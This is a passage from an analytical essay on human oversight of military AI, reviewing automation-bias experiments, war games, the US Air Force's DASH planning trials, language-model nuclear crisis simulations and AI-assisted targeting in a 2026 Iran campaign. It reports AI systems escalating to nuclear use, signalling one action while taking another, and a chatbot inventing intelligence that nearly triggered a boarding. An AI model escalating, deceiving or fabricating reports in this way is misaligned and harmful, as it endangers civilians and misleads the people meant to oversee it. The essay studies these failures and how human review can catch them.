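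The civilian answers date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that this matters little, because the task is the same and most people still know little about AI. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week by the time the cadets took the test, and in Horowitz and Kahn's own results, a small increase in familiarity seems to change how much people rely on AI. Without a new civilian sample, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from West Point rather than from the three years between the tests.

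### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a task closer to approving a real strike than recognising drawings of aircraft. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using information from either the AI or human intelligence officers.

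The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* is the researchers' description of the project, written before they had results. It leaves open whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, although legal scholars often assume it.

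Adding detailed information removed the gap between the two sources. According to the abstract, reproduced in security specialist Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), such explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. A reader's comment under the post describes the added material as three points of source data and says that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, who reviews the recommendations could matter as much as which software produces them.

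This is the most relevant experiment so far, because its participants were military personnel and its interface resembled one that armed forces use. But a lower approval rate for AI than for human officers doesn't show that people catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose only half of the strikes proposed by each deserved approval, and participants approved 80 per cent of the officers' proposals and 70 per cent of the AI's. They would be warier of the AI than of the officers, yet they would still approve at least two-fifths of the AI's bad targets. To show that participants could tell good targets from bad, an experiment would have to compare their decisions with known right answers.

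The effect of explanation is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra detail could close the gap by helping people recognise sound recommendations, or by making all recommendations look more convincing. An army would want the first effect, but the second would lead it to approve more mistaken targets because their explanations were convincing.

Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching them. That might help explain why the results differ from the reports of hurried approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

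### Labels on a gunner's screen

Some software labels what a soldier sees without recommending anything. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested this "vision AI" on trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In a series of short videos, a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, or with a handgun or a phone. The gunner could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

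Each participant watched twelve clips, some with correct labels on the screen, some with wrong labels and some with none. The researchers first tested 54 trainees and found that the labels made no difference. They suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

Most of the trainees' mistakes were shots at the person with the camera, which had an unusual shape. For clear videos in which the stranger wore military clothing and the labels were wrong, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when the stranger had a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the stranger had the camera. In the blurred videos, the chance with the camera fell to 20 per cent. Elsewhere the researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger, which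 is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Many of these mistakes were the kind that a correct on-screen label should prevent, because it identifies odd-looking objects that a gunner can't make out. But trainees felt confident in their decisions regardless of the label, and were even more confident when the video was blurred.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations. The briefing had warned that labels could be wrong, so some trainees may have decided to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Dobos and colleagues point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it, when they may not.

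But the blurred version had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. They made about 54 decisions for each type of label in each set of clips, which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points when comparing two types of label. In one comparison, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant. The results rule out a very large influence in simple scenes, but not a smaller one that would matter over thousands of decisions.

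### Why the results conflict

One experiment found far more deference than any of these. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people a quick series of images, some marked as enemies and others as civilians. They then showed one image again without its mark and asked people to classify it and decide whether to kill. A robot gave random advice. People reversed their decisions in most cases when the advice contradicted them, and their performance became substantially worse.

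An invented example shows how much harm such advice can do. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time when working alone, and a robot gives advice by tossing a coin. If the person gives way in 60 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy falls to 58 per cent.

The experiments differ in how well participants could check the machine.

| Experiment | What participants could check | Response to the machine |
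|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a brief image | Reversed most decisions when it disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice from a person or an AI |
| West Point | The same aircraft, with better recognition skills | Switched in 14% of such rounds |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Video of the person they might shoot | Labels had no detectable effect |
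| *Black Box Warfare* | Details of a proposed strike | Approved fewer strikes than on officers' information |

People tended to defer more to the machine when they could see less for themselves. That pattern would weaken human control in war, because armies use AI largely to handle information that people can't check on their own. A gunner can compare a label with the figure on the screen, but an analyst can't reread months of phone records to check a suspicion score. The Israeli experiment doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because its participants saw only what the system or the officers gave them and were still wary of the AI.

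High stakes alone don't explain the disagreement. Israeli personnel became more averse to the AI when more civilians might die, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave way even when deciding whether to kill. The consequences of rejecting the AI's advice may matter more. In the Israeli experiment, a doubtful officer could be cautious by refusing to approve the strike, which would spare civilians if the AI was wrong. When an incoming aircraft may be hostile, caution instead favours following the machine's advice, because refusing it could get one's own side killed.

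The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because the shortest tasks were also the hardest to check. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the same evidence and change only the time available.

National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were more explainable, although self-described experts engaged with sophisticated algorithms only reluctantly. Self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more often when the software varied how it presented them. An interface designer could therefore raise acceptance by varying the presentation, without giving users a better reason to agree.

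The participants differed too. Holbrook and colleagues tested civilians, as did Horowitz and Kahn. The three experiments with military participants found less deference or none. Military training may encourage people to question a machine, but the military participants also had different tasks from the civilians. None of the experiments shows how a tired reservist would compare with a West Point cadet on the same system.

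The word "aversion" also refers to different comparisons in these studies. The West Point researchers compared each response with a right answer, the Israeli team compared AI with human officers, and the Australians compared labels with no labels. So a soldier could trust an AI less than an officer, ignore its labels on a clear day, and still accept its mistakes when unable to check them.

### Whether a team beats its better member

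An overseer who catches errors may still make the combined result worse by rejecting good advice. Suppose software classifies 900 of 1,000 objects correctly. The overseer corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes but wrongly changes 100 of its correct answers. Together they get 860 right, 40 fewer than the software alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise. Teams tended to gain when the person working alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. A likely reason is that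 people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

A medical trial found something similar with a newer kind of model. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through difficult cases. These doctors scored about the same as those with only conventional resources. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it did not take full advantage of it.

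AI has improved greatly since these experiments. If the pattern still holds, people will lower the team's accuracy in more tasks, as they already do in chess. This weakens Scharre's original claim that centaurs perform best, at least for narrow tasks with a clear right answer and plenty of data. The experiments are weaker evidence about a war in which the enemy feeds the software false data, because the machine's average score in a laboratory may then be a poor guide to whether its next recommendation is right.

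Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, which a targeting officer shouldn't do. Suppose each of the 1,000 objects in the example is a proposed target that the reviewer can only approve or veto. The reviewer stops 60 unlawful or mistaken strikes but also prevents or delays 100 lawful ones. That is an excellent result if the targets are warehouses that will still be there next week, but it may be a terrible one if they are missiles about to hit a city. An army could therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who lowers the team's accuracy, as long as the reviewer's errors do less harm than the ones the reviewer prevents.

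Human oversight then serves to stop the worst mistakes, a more modest purpose than improving the machine's average performance. An experiment to measure this would have to record the harm each error causes as well as the number of errors.

### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The typical cadet finished the West Point test in 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each target would see 96 in an eight-hour shift and about 2,000 in a month. No one in these experiments had been awake all night or had worked through the same kind of list for weeks, and no commander was pressing them about late work. Their decisions did not affect anyone's life or career.

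The machine was also wrong far more often than an army would accept. In the aircraft tests, the researchers chose at random between right and wrong advice, so about half of it was wrong. If software accurate enough for real use makes only one wrong recommendation in a hundred, a reviewer may work a whole shift without seeing an error and start to expect none.

Research on visual search suggests that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If people reviewing military targets also miss more errors when errors are rare, tests with frequent errors overstate how many they would catch in service.

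Months of use could also make people trust the machine less. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it fail, and one notorious strike on civilians might have the same effect on a whole unit. A laboratory session is too short to show whether a good record makes reviewers careless before a bad mistake makes them distrustful.

The experiments also give each participant a question to answer, whereas real software often decides which questions people see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. An officer might carefully examine every target on the screen and never learn that the software had left out a better one, or a reason to wait. To test for this, researchers would have to remove useful options from some participants'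 lists and see whether they looked for them. None of the military experiments did this, and the West Point researchers acknowledge that theirs couldn't detect errors of omission.

Armies could fill some of these gaps by planting false recommendations in long exercises, much as airports test luggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures. A military version could run for weeks, include night shifts and impatient commanders, and make errors as rare as they are in service. Armies would have to hide from the reviewers which targets were false, and keep those targets away from live weapons.

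## War games and simulated crises

Most experiments on automation bias give one person a short task. War games last longer, put people in teams and give them an opponent who reacts. They are often the closest researchers can get to watching leaders in headquarters and cabinets use AI in a major war.

### How a war game differs from an experiment

In a war game, people make choices in an imaginary conflict and then deal with the results, according to the US joint doctrine that Black and Darken (2024) cite. In a typical game, each team plays a country or a headquarters, reads a scenario and submits orders. A control group called the white cell works out the results from rules, dice or its own judgement. It then describes the new situation, and the teams submit more orders.

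Some games are used to train officers and others to answer a question. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that the reasons for players' decisions are as valuable as the decisions themselves, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. If a team ignored a warning from its AI adviser, the players can say whether they distrusted the warning or never noticed it.

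Experiments can use larger samples than war games. A war game can occupy a room full of experts for a day or more, so organisers may run it only once or twice. Suppose half of all teams would escalate a crisis whether or not they had an AI adviser. If the organisers run one game with the adviser and one without, there is a one in four chance that only the team with the adviser will escalate, which would wrongly suggest that the adviser made escalation more likely. If the adviser raised the rate of escalation from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 93 teams with the adviser and 93 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, which is more than 900 experts in teams of five.

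The designer's rules also limit what researchers can learn from a game. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles whose crews had AI to help them understand their surroundings. They had to write each vehicle's abilities into the rules. Researchers can use such a game to explore how a company commander might use an autonomous vehicle, but not to test whether the vehicle would shoot as well as the rules assume.

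*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) retells an old joke that makes the same point. In 1967, Pentagon officials enter every number they can find into a computer, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and get the answer that they won in 1965.

Errors in the rules matter more when armies use games to train AI. Black and Darken describe Chinese efforts to do this with the Mozi war-gaming platform and AlphaWar, a system inspired by a program that mastered the video game *StarCraft II*. A program that learns by playing will exploit whatever the rules reward. If the rules ignore cloud cover, for example, the program may learn to fire heat-seeking weapons through cloud.

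### Games that change who decides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, examined human control by distinguishing forces according to whether humans or machines made the decisions and whether people were aboard. The two can vary separately. Software might decide when a warship with 200 sailors fires, while an uncrewed drone might need a distant officer's approval.

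Wong and colleagues ran a war game of a future conflict in Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The result matches the fear of "flash wars", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the risks analysts expect from military AI. But a single game shows only that such escalation could happen under its rules, not how often it would. Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios.

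Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This suggests that a government might hand control to a machine to convince its enemy that it can't back down, a motive unrelated to speed or workload. In a real crisis, this would work only if the enemy knew about the change.

The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An enemy that sinks a crewed ship kills people and can expect retaliation, while sinking a drone may seem a low-risk way to test an opponent. Replacing sailors with machines could therefore make a battle more likely, even if it saves lives when one happens.

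The 2020 study of mosaic warfare by Clark and colleagues used war games to compare a force of many small units with a traditional one. The planning software was so simple that it gave players little to question. The games are therefore better evidence that commanders could work with such a force than that they would supervise its software properly.

### Staffs with an AI planner

More recent games have used working AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two that the US Army War College observed in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

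The first game was part of a course for officers who plan campaigns for large Army headquarters. When the organisers let one team use Donovan early in the game, the team immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

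Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one hears. The laboratory experiments rarely captured this problem, because their participants judged one recommendation at a time. Here the team had already based its other decisions on the plan containing the mistake, so correcting it meant redoing work. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to an AI. But the organisers had discouraged this team from using Donovan at the outset, and the team became anchored anyway.

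In the second game, students training as Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. After seeing the strategy that Donovan, an AI system, first suggested, they settled on a far less aggressive one. This is a small piece of evidence that people can exercise the kind of oversight that mosaic warfare requires.

Neither the students nor Donovan considered Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models can't reason about situations without precedent because of how they are designed. One exercise can't support so broad a claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. GPT-4o was also more than a year old at the time, and newer models are much stronger. The exercise does show that an AI adviser won't necessarily fill the gaps in a staff's thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and both have argued elsewhere for keeping people in command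 of strategy.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has measured AI planning more systematically in two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers watch military crews work without AI, build tools to help them, and then compare the results.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
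|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Choose a weapon for a known target | Plan a response to a problem that could involve air, sea, space and cyber forces |
| **Time for machines** | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| **Time for people** | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| **Quality** | Machines about as accurate as people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

In the DASH 2 experiment, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check one company's output, so the bottleneck would move from making plans to reviewing them.

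Many of the plans would have needed that review. The Department of War says that 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid in one case, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an error described by Robert Claude, a Space Force general involved in the trials, in which the software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloudy weather. The general expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

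DASH 3 produced the more striking figures, which Henley published in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. However, they compare the best of several tools with the typical human result, and the conditions favoured the software. John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately pressured people with problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

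People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons data shortly before the test. The people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written instructions into a form its software could use. An experienced staff working with familiar forces might have done much better than 48 per cent, and a tool might have done much worse than 97 per cent if its data had been messy or false.

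Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing possible plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order units could carry out. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced events such as airfield closures manually. The software had mishandled weather in DASH 2.

Even with these caveats, the trials count against the idea that people and machines necessarily plan best together. If a tool's plans are right 97 per cent of the time and an officer's are right half the time, an officer who often replaces the tool's plan will usually make the plans worse. But reviewing a plan is easier than writing one, so the officer might still catch many of the tool's errors. The published results cover the speed and quality of the plans, but not how many bad plans the operators stopped.

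Henley reports that the participants' trust in the tools grew during the trial. One said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", a useful starting point for human work, which is roughly how a centaur should operate. But trust could become a problem as the tools improve, because reviewers may miss a larger share of bad plans once they are rare, as people do with rare items in visual searches.

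The Air Force has continued the series. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, quotes Ohlund as reporting "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" after a related trial in May 2026, while the analysis was still under way. In the next DASH, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and air and space operators faced much the same mental workload, according to Edwards (2026) in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The tools are already clearly fast, so the Air Force would now learn more from tests with planted errors than from measuring speed again.

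### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have run war games without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. Each day, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

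In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues added the comparison with human players that Rivera and colleagues' study lacked. They put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. People and models often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. Telling the models who the players were had surprisingly little effect. Simulated teams of pacifists behaved much like simulated teams of "aggressive sociopaths". A government therefore could not assume that telling a model to be cautious would make its military decisions cautious.

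The models in both studies are now several generations old. The studies are mainly useful for showing that the tendency to escalate appeared early. Researchers have since found it in much more capable systems.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

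In each turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

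At least one side threatened or prepared to use nuclear weapons in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. "Tactical nuclear use" also occurred in 95 per cent, and this was the figure that made headlines. Strategic nuclear threats, such as threats to destroy cities, occurred in 76 per cent.

The figure for tactical nuclear use may be somewhat too high. It counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher levels are only threats against cities. A game in which a model threatened a city but never fired a nuclear weapon could therefore count as nuclear use. Many games clearly did include nuclear strikes, so this doesn't overturn the finding.

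The models played very differently.

| Model | Games won against the other models | Reached the level of tactical use or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% of games | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 14%, both times through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Its opponents never adapted to this. Gemini was erratic throughout and deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn of one game.

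GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, and when it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games. In one of these, it held back for most of the game, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes close to the deadline, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned the strikes into a full nuclear war.

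No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

The rates are uncertain because there were only 21 games. Even if the games were a random sample of crises, which they were not, one deliberate all-out attack in 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 24 per cent.

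### Rules that rewarded escalation

The game's rules caused part of this behaviour. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent attacked would widen the gap and lose territory. Threats against cities also gained more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon. Forces suffered losses, but no rule deducted points for civilian deaths. The models didn't see the numerical values assigned to the actions, but they did see the results of earlier turns.

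The written scenarios also encouraged the models to use force. In one, backing down would make allies defect. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, hesitation meant annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A human player who took those instructions literally might also have launched nuclear weapons.

The contrast between games with and without deadlines is hard to interpret because the scenarios with deadlines were also the ones about first strikes, a threatened regime, scarce resources and an unstable standoff. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

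But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because all three models played under the same ones. GPT-5.2 repeatedly accepted defeat in the open-ended games, while Claude won by escalating. In an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which used a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, Google's model was also ruthless and OpenAI's was cooperative to its own detriment. So the choice of model would probably matter to a government that wanted an AI adviser, though nobody yet knows how each would behave in a real crisis.

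Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after the first few strikes. To make deterrence credible, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them, for example by training one model on more material about de-escalation and comparing it with another.

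### An AI general or an AI adviser

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as war games. They argue that such games provide information about models, not about the people who still control nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how two presidents would behave. The objection is weaker for singleton warfare, because the model would then be the commander whose behaviour one wants to predict.

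Even so, the results are more useful for deciding whether to appoint an AI general than for predicting what a particular one would do. GPT-5.2's record is the most worrying. A government that tested it only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was almost too peaceful to be useful, but in a crisis with a deadline it went close to the top of the scale. Peacetime tests cannot include every wording and circumstance that a war might produce, and an enemy might look for the ones that made the model give in or overreact.

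Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that strategists already use models for advice. For mosaic warfare, the most important finding may therefore be that no model chose any of the eight concessions. A cabinet whose AI adviser had the same habits would see many ways to press harder and few ways to concede. Ministers could reject every aggressive option and still never discuss a compromise that the adviser had left out.

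Games between models can't show whether ministers would notice the gap, because that depends on people. To find out, researchers would need to compare many teams of experienced players, some with an AI adviser and some without, looking at the options each team discussed and the one it chose. Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models, rather than teams with and without an adviser. The Army's training exercise comes closer, because its students toned down an AI's proposal, but it had a single group of students and no comparable group working without AI.

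Human players in a war game know that nobody will die. Panda and Reddie say that such players, like governments in public, tend to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model may also treat a crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" as a strategy game. If so, its readiness to launch shows how it plays rather than how it would advise a real president. There is no nuclear war between states against which to check the behavior of either humans or models in these games. Payne points out that the absence of nuclear use since 1945 might be partly luck, so it isn't a reliable standard for how much restraint is normal.

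None of these exercises let an enemy tamper with the AI. Payne's models could deceive each other with false signals, but they couldn't plant false reports in each other's intelligence or alter each other's instructions. The best tool in DASH 3 worked from data that its developers had prepared. Designers could easily add a team to corrupt the AI's information and see whether the human players noticed before acting on it, which would be a harder test of human oversight than another contest over speed.

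AI could make such games cheaper. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior US Air Force official said at the end of November 2026 that AI would transform military war games. Panda and Reddie propose using language models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and analyse the notes from discussions, while people continue to make the decisions. This would shorten the long breaks in which the white cell works out what happened, so organisers could run a game more often. They would still have to find hundreds of officers and officials to play, and would be tempted to replace missing players with models.

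## What recent wars show

Real wars put people under pressures that laboratories and war games can't reproduce. But nobody plants known errors in a real campaign or makes half the reviewers work without software, and armed forces reveal little of what happens inside a headquarters. Researchers therefore have to examine a few cases closely and compare them.

### How to read a strike as evidence

Wars are seldom similar enough for a comparison to isolate one cause. Those in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine differ in enemy, terrain and weapons as well as in software. Comparison works best when two cases are alike in most ways but differ in one suspected cause. For example, if two headquarters used the same software against the same enemy, and only the one with a tight deadline made many mistakes, the deadline would be a likely cause.

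Process tracing, which follows one case step by step, can help where comparison can't. It often uses a *hoop test*, which checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right, and a *smoking-gun test*, which looks for evidence that would be hard to explain any other way. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence proves little. Suppose a missile hits a bakery, and critics say that software generated the target. If the bakery was on a target list before anyone switched the software on, that explanation fails a hoop test. A message in which an officer admits approving the strike without opening the file would be a smoking gun for careless review.

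For each proposed target, an investigator would want to know how old the intelligence was, what the software added, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them, how long each reviewer spent, and what any strike hit. Refused targets matter as much as approved ones. Armed forces routinely describe their software as support for a human decision, so official labels are of little use for placing a system in the typology, and the placement has to depend on what people did.

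### Maven and the speed of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, so the average after the first day was about 320 a day.

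Maven brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence into one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and work out the fuel and munitions needed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them.

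Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts might describe the same work, since a program that moves a known site to the top of a list has in some sense "suggested" it. But whether Claude finds targets or only sorts those that people have already found makes a large difference to human control.

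The figure of 1,000 is the number of targets US and Israeli forces hit. It doesn't show how many of them software found, or how long anyone spent on each. The United States had been compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran for decades, which means it had done much of the first day's work years before Maven existed.

An older staffing comparison gives a better indication of what the software changes. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps had developed its methods in exercises, and the comparison covers output, not accuracy. If 20 people working twelve hours each had to check 1,000 targets in one day, each target would get about 14 minutes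 of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the checking. Nobody has published how many people checked the Iranian targets, so this is only a guide to how much checking an army could lose if it used the software solely to cut staff.

Some of the speed came from getting information to pilots faster rather than from choosing targets. Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. A missile launcher could kill a pilot before a warning that takes half an hour arrives, and few people would want to delay that warning for human review.

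By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The targeting systems don't assess whether strikes are bringing victory closer. If so, the software affected how fast the United States fought but didn't determine its aims, and there is no public evidence that any AI system chose them.

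AI came closer to a decision of that size in another episode. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that US forces nearly boarded the ship. Walker (2026) points out in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* that the analysis had a human author, so anyone reading it further up the chain of command could have taken the claim for a person's finding. Erskine and Miller describe this advisory route to war, but with advice from a system built for presidents rather than an analyst's chatbot.

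### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children.

The error began long before the strike. The school building had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and given public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. CENTCOM officers later drew up coordinates from the old data. Staff entered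 the site in Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

The site had been on file as a military target for years, which rules out the explanation that AI picked out the school by mistake. Three other explanations remain.

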